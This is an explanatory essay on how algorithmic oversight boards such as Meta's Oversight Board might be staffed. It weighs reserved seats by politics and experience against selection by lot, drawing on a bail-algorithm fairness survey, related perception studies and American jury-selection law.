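# Political and Experiential Diversity on Algorithmic Oversight Boards: What Jury Research Predicts

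## How oversight boards and juries are chosen

An algorithmic oversight board is a standing group, separate from the team that builds or runs an algorithm, that reviews the algorithm's decisions or the rules it follows. These algorithms help judges decide on bail and companies decide which posts stay online, and many of the questions they raise are not about engineering. For example, people disagree about whether a bail algorithm should be allowed to use a defendant's age or juvenile offenses, so a board's answer may depend on who sits on it.

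Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, put questions of this sort to 329 people in the United States. They described an algorithm that helps judges with bail decisions and named eight facts it might use, among them prior offenses, the current charge, age, gender and race. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that using each fact was fair. Left and right ranked the eight facts in much the same order, but left-leaning respondents generally gave lower ratings whatever the fact. People who had attended a bail hearing also answered differently from people who had not. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that those who compose oversight boards should consider both politics and direct experience, which means having personally been through the kind of decision that the algorithm makes or informs.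 (Attending a hearing is a loose measure of that, since lawyers and relatives attend too.)

Political and experiential diversity are separate proposals, and a board could adopt either one alone. A politically balanced board might have no member who had ever been in a bail court, and a board full of former defendants might lean heavily to one side politically.

### What a board may have to do

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, called the subject understudied and listed six responsibilities that a company could give such a board, from advising its directors to protecting whistleblowers. Sorting a board's work into three tasks helps in deciding who should sit on it.

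An oversight board may review single decisions, upholding or reversing outcomes that people appeal. It may also set rules for a system, such as which facts about a person a bail algorithm may use. Boards may also check technical claims, such as whether a risk score is as accurate as its vendor says, and check whether a company's risk assessment has missed a hazard. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could commission an outside audit for this, or a red team, which attacks a system to find its weak points.

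Whether a stated error rate is correct is a factual question, and a member's politics should not change the answer, but no measurement can settle whether it is fair to use a defendant's juvenile record. The bail survey provides direct evidence only about rule-setting, because its respondents did not decide cases or check statistics.

Boards also differ in how much power they hold. An ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, could give only non-binding advice. Nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022 after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

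### Meta's Oversight Board

The running example is the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta, then called Facebook, announced it in 2018. According to the board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company had accepted that executives should not make such consequential decisions alone, and users could see little of the algorithms and processes that determined what stayed up. The board is only partly an algorithmic oversight board, because human moderators as well as software make the decisions it reviews. But it publishes its rules in detail, which few comparable bodies do.

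Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019), Meta picked the Oversight Board's co-chairs and then chose the other first members jointly with them. In 2023 the Oversight Board announced that Meta would withdraw from selection once two pending appointments were complete. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), a membership committee of serving members now identifies gaps in regional representation and expertise, takes nominations from the public, interviews candidates and proposes a slate. The full board votes on each candidate. The trustees of the trust that funds the board then have 30 days to appoint or reject those who win a majority.

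The Oversight Board's membership page, *Get to Know Our Board Members*, states that Meta has no further role in selecting members. This is accurate for the selection of candidates, but Meta still funds the trust and appoints the trustees, who make the final decision on each candidate. However, the trustees may not interfere in cases, and they may remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, not for a decision on content.

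In July 2026 the Oversight Board had 20 members. The version of its charter adopted in February 2023 allows 11 to 40 (Oversight Board, 2023). The board originally expected to reach 40, but after three years of work it decided that 26 was the best number for timely deliberation, and it has since shrunk below that. Members serve up to three three-year terms.

A standard case goes to a panel of five; the full board seldom hears a case from the start. The panel is drawn at random from the available members and includes at least one from the region that the post mainly affects. It aims for consensus and otherwise decides by majority, and nobody may abstain. The other members then see the draft decision, and a majority of the full board can send the case to a new panel.

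In research on group decisions, a vote is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. If a five-member panel splits three to two, each of the three votes on the winning side is pivotal, while in a four-to-one split none is. A peer effect is a change in one member's vote caused by who else sits on the panel. A new member can therefore change a result by casting a pivotal vote or by leading a colleague to vote differently.

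The board can order Meta to leave an individual post up, take it down or cover it with a warning screen, and Meta must comply within seven days unless doing so could break the law. The board can only advise on Meta's rules. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days to a recommendation or a policy advisory opinion (the board's view on a content policy, often at Meta's request), but need not do what either proposes. According to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response can be a refusal. The charter does not give the board power to order changes to Meta's software or certify its accuracy. A board on this model could only offer an opinion on the bail question of which facts an algorithm may use.

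The charter requires members to show, collectively, "a broad range of knowledge, competencies, diversity, and expertise." The bylaws add one requirement that an outsider could check. The membership should cover seven world regions, and the board has six months to fill any gap. Political diversity appears only in looser statements. In 2019, Facebook committed to strive for it alongside geographic, gender, social and religious diversity, but conceded that a board of limited size could not represent every aspect. In practice, the 20 members have some political range. They include Michael McConnell, whom a Republican president nominated to a federal appeals court, John Samples of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Suzanne Nossel, who served in the Obama administration. Neither the charter nor the bylaws reserve seats for any political leaning, or for users whose posts Meta has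 removed.

Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) reports that many people consulted on the Oversight Board's draft charter stressed that "the board is not a parliament" and did not want members to speak for a constituency. Critics have still disputed the board's membership.

### From the voter list to the jury box

American courts choose jurors from a master list of names. According to the U.S. Courts' *Juror Selection Process*, federal courts compile theirs from state voter lists and add other sources, such as lists of licensed drivers, where voters alone would not represent the community. The court draws names at random and sends each person a questionnaire to determine who is eligible. It then draws again from the eligible people and summons them.

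Most people summoned for jury duty are not seated on a jury. The National Center for State Courts estimated from a 2007 survey that state courts mailed about 32 million summonses a year and seated about 1.5 million jurors, or roughly one for every 21 summonses.

A court chooses a jury from a larger group of people it calls in, known as the jury pool or venire. American law requires the pool, though not the seated jury, to come from a fair cross-section of the community. About 30 people can be enough for one criminal trial. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Jury Selection Procedure*, one judge's rules for criminal cases provide for 12 jurors and let the defense remove ten people and the government six without giving a reason. That adds up to 28 people, before the judge excuses anyone. Some courts call far more. New Jersey Courts figures for 2018 show a median of 122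 people for a criminal trial, compared with a recommended 70.

In the courtroom, the judge, the lawyers or both question the pool, a stage called voir dire. *Jury Selection Procedures in United States District Courts* (Bermant, 1982) reports that in the federal courts the removals that follow begin with challenges for cause, in which the judge removes a potential juror who cannot be impartial. Lawyers may request any number of these. Gallatin County's *The Jury Selection Process*, a guide for jurors in Montana, gives the example of an auto theft trial and a potential juror whose own car was stolen the week before. A court may thus remove someone because of a recent experience similar to the case, while the bail survey suggests seeking out such people for a board.

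The lawyers then make peremptory challenges, which remove potential jurors without a stated reason. Each side has a fixed number, which in federal court rises to 20 when the government seeks the death penalty (OpenJurist, *18 USC Appendix Rule 24*). The judge and lawyers can shape the jury only by removing people from a randomly drawn pool, whereas the membership committee at Meta's board appoints members for their qualities.

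The people who remain, usually 12, are the seated jury and decide the case. The Supreme Court accepted juries of six in *Williams v. Florida* (1970), and the Bureau of Justice Statistics later counted seven states that used six or eight jurors for felonies that did not carry the death penalty. In 2024 the Court declined to hear an argument that felony trials require 12. Under a unanimity rule, a single juror can block a verdict on a jury of six or 12, but a group that makes up a tenth of the pool is more likely to have no members on the smaller jury.

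Jurors decide the facts of a case, and the judge tells them the law. If the law requires that a defendant knew an act was a crime, the jury decides whether this defendant knew, but not whether the law should require knowledge. A jury's work is therefore much more like a board's review of single decisions than like rule-setting.

Many countries use lay judges instead of juries. Lay judges are non-lawyers who decide cases with a professional judge, usually for a fixed term. Jurors deliberate without a judge and normally serve for only one trial.

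### Ways of weighting a board

Weighting means fixing in advance how many seats go to people of a given political leaning or experience. The mildest form is a minimum number of seats. Meta's board already works this way for geography, since its members are drawn from seven regions and each panel includes a regional member.

A stricter form gives each group seats in proportion to its share of the population. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared their respondents with a 2016 Pew survey in which 33 percent of Americans were liberals or Democrats, 34 percent moderates or independents and 29 percent conservatives or Republicans. On a board of 20, those groups would get about seven, seven and six seats. The same survey taken a few years later would give a slightly different split, so somebody would have to decide when to update the seats. One way to fill seats proportionally is a stratified lottery,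 which selects people at random under quotas so that the panel matches the population on chosen traits.

Proportional shares do little for small groups. About 15 percent of respondents in the bail survey had attended a bail hearing, and that probably overstates the share in the population, because the researchers deliberately recruited former jurors, crime victims and people who had been to prison. Even at 15 percent, people who had attended a hearing would fill only three of 20 board seats. If the board then drew panels of five at random, about 40 percent of the panels would include none of them. Anyone who wants someone with direct experience to hear every case has to apply the quota to panels or use deliberate over-representation, which gives a group more seats than its proportional share.

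A board could also keep the same members and weight their votes, so that a former defendant's vote might count double on a bail question. The bylaws of Meta's Oversight Board rule this out because they give each member one vote on each matter.

People disagree about whether members of an algorithmic oversight board should be chosen for their political leanings, their direct experience, both or neither. Some would reserve seats on these grounds, arguing that people who differ in politics or experience judge fairness differently and that a board without them will miss something. Others would draw members by lot from the general population, so that no company or official chooses which views are represented. A third group would select for competence and for independence from the company or agency under review, without trying to balance members' politics or experience.

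## The case for reserving seats by politics and experience

People who favor reserved seats reasonably argue that if views on fairness vary systematically with politics or experience, whoever picks a board's members influences its rules, intentionally or not. Fixing the allocation of seats in advance at least makes that influence visible.

The argument matters in practice only if the differences between people are large enough to change a board's decisions. The bail survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on this.

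### The bail survey

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues first released their paper in 2020, but the 329 responses in its current version date from December 2021. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents read about an algorithm modeled on COMPAS, a tool that courts in several American jurisdictions use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The eight facts come from real Florida court data. They are the defendant's prior offenses, age, gender and race, the description and degree of the current charge, and the numbers of juvenile felonies and misdemeanors. Higher ratings on the seven-point scale mean the respondent found using the fact fairer.

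Respondents also reported their politics, demographics and five kinds of experience: whether they had heard of COMPAS, had a job or education in law or crime, had a close friend or relative with such a job or education, had attended a bail hearing, and had served on a jury.

The average rating across all eight facts was 4.06, almost exactly the midpoint. The researchers used regression to estimate how ratings changed with each characteristic while holding the others constant. They coded political leaning from 0 (very liberal) to 4 (very conservative). Each one-point increase on this scale was associated with an average rating 0.236 points higher, so the two extremes differed by about one point. No other characteristic had a statistically significant association with the average rating.

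The political gap was widest for juvenile records, at 0.353 points per step for felonies and 0.405 for misdemeanors. It was about 0.2 for five of the other facts and not significant for gender. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point to older research in which American conservatives tended to explain crime by individual choices and liberals by social conditions. Someone who blames a teenager's arrests on how police treated the neighborhood will be slower to count them against that person as an adult.

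People who had attended a bail hearing rated juvenile felonies 0.824 points lower than people who had not, and juvenile misdemeanors 0.700 points lower. These are big differences for one individual, and the one on felonies equals a move of more than two steps to the left politically. But these respondents did not differ significantly on the other six facts or on the overall average, so there is no clear sign that they disliked the algorithm in general.

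Demographic effects were weak. Age and education had no significant link with any of the eight ratings. Men rated the use of race about a quarter of a point fairer than other respondents. White respondents rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.41 points less fair than respondents of color did. Self-interest would predict the reverse, since police arrest young people of color more often. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues still advised boards to pay attention to race and gender, partly because of other research.

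The survey has several weaknesses. Half the respondents were liberals or Democrats, few were very conservative, and 60 percent had a bachelor's degree, twice the national share. Only about 48 of the 329 had attended a bail hearing. They were not randomly assigned to attend, so those who went may already have thought differently about juvenile records. Even fewer respondents worked in law, and the survey had only a 65 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so the lack of a finding for this group is weak evidence that no difference exists.

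Testing ten characteristics against eight facts produces 80 comparisons, so a few will look significant by luck. A common safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With the correction applied to all 80, the political gaps on the two juvenile facts remain significant, but the two bail-hearing results do not. Although this correction is strict and the two bail-hearing results point in the same direction, the survey supports the political claim much more firmly than the claim about experience.

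### A board of nine

The regression can give a rough forecast of what a board would decide. Suppose that a board of nine allows the algorithm to use a fact if the members' mean rating is above 4, and that each member rates as the regression predicts. Suppose also, for now, that the members differ only in politics and otherwise match the published model's reference person, who is aged 18 to 24, has no bachelor's degree, is neither male nor white, and has had none of the five experiences.

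For juvenile misdemeanors, the predicted rating is 3.386 plus 0.405 for each step to the right. With a mean leaning of 1, the board's mean rating is 3.79 and it forbids the use of this fact. With a mean leaning of 2, the rating is 4.20 and the board allows it. Replacing three members at 1 with three very conservative members would be enough to move the mean leaning by that full step. The same arithmetic for all eight facts gives these ratings:

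| Fact about the defendant | Leaning 0 (very liberal) | Leaning 1 | Leaning 2 | Leaning 4 (very conservative) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of charge | 5.67 | 5.88 | 6.09 | 6.50 | Always |
| Degree of charge | 5.67 | 5.87 | 6.08 | 6.49 | Always |
| Prior offenses | 5.37 | 5.57 | 5.78 | 6.20 | Always |
| Juvenile felonies | 4.15 | 4.50 | 4.86 | 5.56 | Always |
| Juvenile misdemeanors | 3.39 | 3.79 | 4.20 | 5.01 | Only above about 1.5 |
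| Age | 2.60 | 2.81 | 3.03 | 3.46 | Never |
| Gender | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.64 | 1.85 | Never |
| Race | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.46 | 1.85 | Never |

A board's politics changes one of its eight decisions about which facts to allow. A very conservative board would still forbid the use of race, and a very liberal one would still allow prior offenses, because political groups rank the facts almost identically. For the same reason, a board asked to pick the five fairest facts would pick the same five whatever its politics. Political balance therefore matters most when a board has to set a cutoff for fairness and the fact in question lies close to it.

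A supporter of reserved seats could reasonably answer that people need a board for the facts that are hard to decide whether an algorithm may consider. Whether a bail algorithm may consider prior offenses is easy enough to answer without a nine-person board.

The choice of reference person makes little difference. For nine white male graduates aged 35 to 44, the rating for juvenile misdemeanors goes from 3.87 to 4.27 between leanings 1 and 2, so the decision flips in the same place. Age would nearly pass on a very conservative board of such men, at 3.97. Statistical uncertainty is a bigger problem, because the margin of error on the starting rating of 3.39 is more than half a point either way. The real crossing point could therefore be well above or below 1.5, and the example should not be read as a prediction about any actual board.

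If one of the nine members has bail-court experience, the mean rating falls by 0.09 points for juvenile felonies (0.824 divided by nine) and by 0.08 for misdemeanors. On the board with a mean leaning of 2, the rating for misdemeanors would fall from 4.20 to 4.12, and the board would still allow them. Three such members could reverse that decision by their ratings alone. Even nine could not do so for felonies, because the rating would fall only to 4.03.

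So a single former defendant's own rating would barely change the board's mean, and the seat would have to work by persuasion. If that member also persuaded each of the other eight to lower their rating for misdemeanors by only 0.14 points, the mean would fall just below 4 and the board would forbid the use of this fact. But the respondents in the bail survey answered alone, so the survey can't show whether colleagues would listen. People also disagree about whether the member would be bringing them information or bias.

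### Other surveys

Researchers had already looked for demographic differences in this area and mostly found none. Albach (2021), in *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, surveyed 2,157 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged which facts an algorithm could fairly use in one of six areas: bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance rates, loans or unemployment aid. Albach tested whether nine demographic measures, covering age, education, income, gender and ethnicity, predicted the answers. Only five of 504 tests were significant. Albach also ran 4,032 tests on people's beliefs about the facts, such as whether a fact was reliable or private, and 16 were significant.

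Albach used a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which could have missed small differences, and most respondents were young white men. But if the result is roughly right, a board could be mixed by age, gender and ethnicity and still have a narrow range of opinion on these questions. That gives some support to considering politics, but the study did not test this because politics was not among its nine measures.

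A systematic review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), likewise found only a few studies with demographic effects. It also lists the differences Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had reported by 2020: women objected more than men to the use of gender, younger people objected to the use of sensitive facts, and conservatives accepted the use of race and gender more readily than liberals did. In the data from December 2021, the first two differences are gone. The political difference remains for race but is no longer significant for gender. The same researchers had also found a political gap in 2018, so politics has been a more consistent predictor than any other characteristic they have tried. This evidence would be more convincing if an unconnected team had found the gap too.

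The closest later study, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), comes from an overlapping team. It reports two experiments, one on hiring with 598 people and one on bail with 595. Each participant read about an algorithm that treated all groups equally, one that favored historically marginalized groups (which the researchers call affirmative), one that favored historically privileged groups, or one whose treatment of groups wasn't described. Participants then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

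In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more. In bail, political leaning did not significantly change how people compared the algorithms, although the trend looked similar. Race did change how they compared them, and participants of color rated the affirmative bail algorithm higher than white participants did on all four measures. Both kinds of disagreement were small, with politics and race each accounting for 2 or 3 percent of the variation that other factors left unexplained, compared with 14 to 24 percent for the type of algorithm.

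Lima and colleagues asked how an algorithm should treat groups rather than which facts it should use, so their result is not a failed replication. But it weakens the case for balancing a board by politics alone, because a politically balanced board with only white members could miss the main disagreement about affirmative bail algorithms.

Another of their results slightly supports reserving seats. Some participants first read two paragraphs about historical discrimination in hiring or bail, and this made no measurable difference to their views of the algorithms. If a written briefing does not change people's views, a board may be unable to make up for a missing member by commissioning a background paper. However, two paragraphs is a weak intervention, and the experiment did not compare it with having a person in the room. Lima and colleagues suggest trying personal accounts of discrimination,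 since other researchers have found that personal stories can bridge political divides.

In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) asked 234 Americans with college degrees what a tool for predicting reoffending should take into account. Criminal history was supported by 91.5 percent, age by 35.5 percent, sex by 17.5 percent and race by 6 percent, the same order as in the bail survey. These totals cover the whole sample, so they don't show the gap between left and right. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the bail-hearing comparison with a larger number of people who had attended a hearing.

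Demographics may matter more when people are judging online content. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports how 262 people rated the offensiveness of online comments. On the same comments, Black raters scored 0.18 points above the comparison group and Hispanic raters 0.41 points below it. Ratings also differed by age, but hardly at all between men and women. Meta's Oversight Board reviews posts and comments, so these results may predict its disagreements better than a survey about bail.

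### Complaints about Meta's board

When Facebook named the Oversight Board's first members in 2020, some critics were most concerned about who was missing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that a quarter of the members were American and that others lived or worked in the United States. Yet many of the communities that suffer most from moderation mistakes are elsewhere. EFF said the board had too few members from the Middle East, North Africa and Southeast Asia, no transgender members, and no advocates for LGBTQ or disabled people. It also quoted journalist Kara Swisher's complaint in the New York Times that the board had "no one truly affected by the dangerous side of Facebook."

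Swisher's complaint calls for members with direct experience, and EFF gave a practical reason to take it seriously. A board whose members know little about content moderation has to rely on Facebook to explain it, and Facebook had a reputation for secrecy. A member who already knows how moderation goes wrong can tell when the company's account is incomplete. This is perhaps the best argument for experience on a company's board, and it does not depend on any theory of fairness.

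There are different kinds of experience with moderation, though. A user whose posts Facebook has removed knows what an appeal is like but may know nothing about how the rules work across millions of posts. EFF wanted the board to include people with each kind of knowledge. It also noted that the board can call on outside experts, which is an easier way to get missing knowledge, although they have no vote.

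EFF did not ask for a balance of left and right. It thought the board already looked too concerned with American disputes, such as whether Facebook treated conservative speakers unfairly. Anyone who wants political seats on a global board has to say whose politics they mean, because the American scale from very liberal to very conservative will not fit most of the world.

Disputes over members can end a board. Schuett and colleagues report that Google shut down its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, following opposition to some of its members. A published rule for allocating seats would at least explain why a controversial member is there, but it might also guarantee that every board has such a member.

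### Reserved seats on juries

For more than seven hundred years, first in England and later also in America, the law in certain cases reserved half the seats on a jury for foreigners. Such a jury was called *de medietate linguae*, or "of the half tongue." The practice began in the twelfth century with cases involving Jews, whom the English regarded as aliens. Because foreign jurors held half the seats rather than a token one, they did not have to rely on persuasion alone.

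Modern proposals to reserve jury seats have mostly concerned race. Sheri Johnson, a law professor at Cornell, argued that Black defendants should have a right to at least three Black jurors, according to the legal journalist Stuart Taylor. In a population that is 12 percent Black, a random jury of 12 would include three or more Black jurors only about one time in six, so her proposal would deliberately over-represent Black people on these juries.

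The sociologist Hiroshi Fukurai, who published a book on the subject in 2003, argued that mixed juries would improve a case before it reached the jury room. He reasoned that prosecutors who expect minority jurors cannot rely on racial stereotypes, and that investigators have to gather evidence with those jurors in mind. Similarly, a company might prepare its submissions more carefully if it knew former defendants would read them. This effect would be valuable even if the reserved members never changed a vote, but it would be hard to measure.

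One objection to reserving seats is that it shuts out other candidates. In *Powers v. Ohio*, as *The Effects of Race-Conscious Jury Selection on Public Confidence* explains, the Supreme Court held that potential jurors have a right not to be excluded from serving because of their skin color. A racial quota excludes people on that basis. The legal point does not transfer directly to political leaning or bail-court experience, but people turned away for their politics may feel just as wronged.

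Taylor also worried about where such rules would lead, and wondered whether a New Jersey ruling might be a first step toward a right to a jury of one's racial peers. A board faces a similar problem, because each group that wins a seat strengthens the next group's claim to a seat.

Richards's *The Discreet Charm of the Mixed Jury* begins with the Crown Heights case, in which a well-meant attempt to balance a jury went badly. In 1991 a Jewish driver struck two Black children in Brooklyn, and in the violence that followed someone stabbed an Orthodox Jewish man. A state jury acquitted Lemrick Nelson, who was Black, and federal prosecutors then charged him and another man. The federal judge arranged a jury balanced by race and religion. It convicted both men, but in 2002 an appeals court threw out the convictions, partly because of how the judge had chosen the jury.

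### Jury Learning

Reserved seats also rest on the assumption that people will judge roughly as their group does. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system for identifying toxic online comments that makes it possible to examine this assumption. Ordinary moderation software learns from many people's labels and usually ends up with the majority's view. In the data Gordon and colleagues used, that amounted to a jury that was 74 percent white, although nobody had chosen that makeup. This is good support for the claim that leaving composition alone is also a choice.

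Their system instead learns to predict how each individual labeler would rate a comment. The user specifies a jury of 12 by race, gender and political affiliation. The software draws modeled labelers who fit that specification and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this process 100 times and takes the median result. It can also find the smallest change in jury membership that would reverse a decision.

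Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries and could analyze 16 of the designs. On average, these juries reversed about 14 percent of a standard classifier's decisions. They tended to reverse decisions on comments that the original labelers had disagreed about. Seven moderators said they gave groups more or less voice based on the groups' relevant experience or knowledge.

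The moderators nearly tripled the share of non-white jurors and greatly increased the share of non-binary jurors, but they did not significantly change the shares of liberals and conservatives, so the 14 percent figure is not evidence for political balance. The standard classifier was also a different kind of model, so some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with who was on the jury. And because modeled jurors never talk to each other, the figure leaves out persuasion, which is the only way a single experienced member could matter.

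The prediction errors are more informative about reserved seats. On a scale from 0 to 4, the standard classifier's predictions of individuals' ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. A version given only people's groups was off by 0.81, and the full version, which also had information about the individuals, was off by 0.61. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from the information about individuals, so group membership alone is a fairly weak guide to how a new board member will judge.

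Gordon and colleagues warned against treating a group as if it had a single voice. They also warned that whoever sets a jury's composition could deliberately leave out a relevant group, and that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own policies. They recommended publishing the composition.

Later researchers have disagreed about how much group membership adds. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports no significant benefit from modeling four demographic traits in toxicity ratings. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports a substantial contribution when the model combines traits instead of treating them separately. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a system that uses demographics, matches or beats Jury Learning, and trains about twice as fast.

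If combinations of traits are what count, a board can easily have too few seats to cover them all. Three political leanings, two levels of bail-court experience (some or none), two genders and two age groups make 24 combinations, more than the Oversight Board has members.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, extends the idea from judging comments to choosing an AI system's answers. The system drafts several answers, modeled jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman found that both the jury's composition and the voting rule could substantially change the result. The jurors were simulated people designed to disagree, with values attributed to the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so the size of the effect among real people is unknown. Arguments about seats can easily overlook the voting rule, but a company that controlled how a board votes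 would still have considerable influence over its decisions, even if it no longer controlled the board's membership.

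## The case for drawing members by lot

Supporters of a lottery would draw a board's members at random from the public. Reserving seats requires somebody to decide which groups get them and how many each group gets, and these supporters don't want anyone to have that power. Under a lottery, a former defendant or a committed conservative would sit on the board only if the draw picked one.

The oldest argument for drawing members by lot is that it keeps the people who would otherwise choose them from packing the panel. Schwartzberg's *The impartial jury and democracy* describes how English sheriffs once picked jurors by hand, and how some took bribes to favor one side or to let wealthy men avoid service. In 1730, after centuries of complaints, Parliament had courts draw the names by lot to stop sheriffs from packing juries. It was hardly trying to make juries resemble the population, since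 only people with enough property could serve.

A company that appoints its own oversight board is in much the same position as the sheriff. Conti and Seele, in *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, note that critics accuse the industry of using ethics boards for show. They propose filling the boards through "qualified informed lotteries," a two-step procedure that combines a random draw with the methods of a citizens' assembly, in which a group of people, chosen partly at random, meet to study a public question and recommend a policy. They expect this to limit lobbying, make boards harder to misuse and give the public a larger part in decisions. These reasons would hold even if randomly chosen members judged fairness no better than experts do.

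### A representative pool but not a representative jury

American courts apply part of this idea through the fair cross-section rule, which they limit to the jury pool for reasons that are directly relevant to oversight boards.

In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Billy Taylor's conviction for aggravated kidnapping. Louisiana called women for jury service only if they had filed a written declaration that they wanted to serve. Women made up 53 percent of the eligible people in the district, but only 12 of the 1,800 people drawn for jury pools over about eleven months. Taylor's own pool of 175 had no women. The Court held that a jury can protect defendants from an overzealous prosecutor or a biased judge only if large groups are not missing from the pool, and that public confidence in the courts also depends on this. It required women's presence in the pool without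 claiming that they reach different verdicts, and accepted, quoting an earlier case, that their absence might make no difference in a given trial.

In *Duren v. Missouri* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court turned the fair-cross-section rule into a three-part test. A defendant must show that the missing people are a "distinctive" group, that their share of jury pools is unreasonably low relative to their share of the community, and that the selection system itself causes the shortfall. The defendant does not have to show that anyone intended it. In Jackson County, Missouri, women could decline jury service on the first questionnaire and again when the summons arrived, and the county treated those who didn't appear as having declined. Women were 54 percent of the county's adults but 26.7 percent of the people summoned and 14.5 percent of those who came, and all 12 of Duren's jurors were men.

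Daniel Holland tried to extend the rule to the seated jury. His pool in Illinois had 30 people, two of them Black, and the prosecutor removed both with peremptory challenges. Five of the nine justices ruled against Holland in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holland v. Illinois* (1990). Justice Scalia wrote for them that the Constitution demands an impartial jury, not a representative one, and that a representative pool is a means to impartiality. A state that could fill the pool with people hostile to defendants would in effect have unlimited peremptory challenges. Once the pool is fair, each side may remove the people it expects to favor the other. If juries also had to mirror the community, lawyers could hardly use these challenges. (A separate constitutional rule forbids prosecutors to remove jurors because of their race, but Holland's appeal did not rest on it.)

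Judges in death-penalty cases remove potential jurors who oppose the death penalty so strongly that they could not follow the law. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the defendant argued that this left a jury more inclined to convict. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that he was right about this but ruled against him. It held that people whose only shared trait is an attitude that prevents them from doing a juror's duty are not a distinctive group. It also rejected the idea that a jury is impartial when its members' leanings cancel out, because judges would then face the "Sisyphean task" of giving every jury the proper number of Democrats and Republicans, young and old people, executives and laborers.

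The majority also pointed to McCree's admission that the same 12 people could have ended up on his jury by chance. The justices could not see why a jury should be biased if the state's rules produced it but impartial if chance did. This argument is unconvincing because chance produces a tilted jury only now and then, and in either direction, while a rule that always removes the same kind of person tilts every jury the same way. The Court itself relied on this difference in *Holland* when it worried about states stacking the pool. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Forty Years After Supreme Court Upheld Death Qualification of Juries* notes that a substantial part of the public opposes the death penalty, so the rule can remove many people.

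These cases raise the question of why it should matter where jurors come from if each one decides only on the evidence, especially since nobody expects a judge to represent a cross-section of the public. Schwartzberg answers that "impartial" has two meanings. A person is impartial if she is disinterested, meaning free from bias and willing to decide on the evidence. A jury is impartial because it was put together so that each side's leanings check the other's, which Schwartzberg calls "balanced partiality." In this view, a representative pool guards against an official stacking the list, a jury leaning heavily one way, and public suspicion of the verdict, all of which can occur even if no individual juror is biased.

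The distinction probably matters more for an oversight board that sets rules, because evidence alone can't settle what the rules should be. A member may have no conflict of interest and still lean left or right. Drawing lots prevents anyone from stacking the board, but it balances members' political leanings only on average over many boards, and a company usually has just one.

Even if a board is balanced by party, the official who appoints its members can leave it without a quorum. The president appoints the members of the U.S. Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, and no party may hold more than three of its six seats. According to Schwartzberg, the commission lost its quorum because the president removed its chair and did not fill other vacancies. A lottery would have been harder to obstruct in this way, at least if its rules set a date for each draw.

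Some legal scholars want juries to be more politically balanced but still drawn by lot. No court has treated a political party as a distinctive group, but Jolly (2025), in *Red Juries & Blue Juries*, argues that courts should. One of Jolly's examples is Washington, D.C., where the Democratic candidate won 92.1 percent of the vote in 2020. Some defendants charged over the January 6 attack on the Capitol asked to move their trials because of the city's politics, and judges there refused every request. Jolly proposes that courts use the party registrations in voter lists to summon Republicans, Democrats and independents in proportion to their numbers, or to send extra summonses to the local political minority. DeKalb County, Georgia, once used a similar method, sorting its jury lists into 36 groups by age, gender and race so that every jury pool was proportional.

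Even a perfectly proportional jury pool would do little to represent Washington's political minority. If jurors had voted as the city did, about 37 percent of random 12-person juries would consist entirely of people who voted for the candidate who won the city.

### How often a small board misses a group

That figure comes from a formula. If a share *p* of the population has some trait, the chance that a random board of *n* people includes no one with that trait is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *n*. The table applies the formula to a trait held by 5 percent of people, to the 14.6 percent of respondents in the bail survey who had attended a bail hearing, and to the 29 percent of Americans who were conservatives or Republicans in the 2016 Pew survey.

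| Share of people with the trait | None on a board of 5 | None on a board of 12 | None on a board of 20 | None on a board of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 54% | 36% | 3% |
| 14.6% | 45% | 15% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 29% | 18% | 2% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A board of 12 drawn by lot would almost always include a conservative and would usually include someone who had attended a bail hearing, but more often than not it would include no one from a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. A board needs 59 randomly chosen members to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one person from such a group.

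Boards of five, the size of the standard panels of Meta's Oversight Board, do badly on every row of the table. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978) that five jurors are too few for a criminal trial, partly because several justices thought five people could not truly represent a community.

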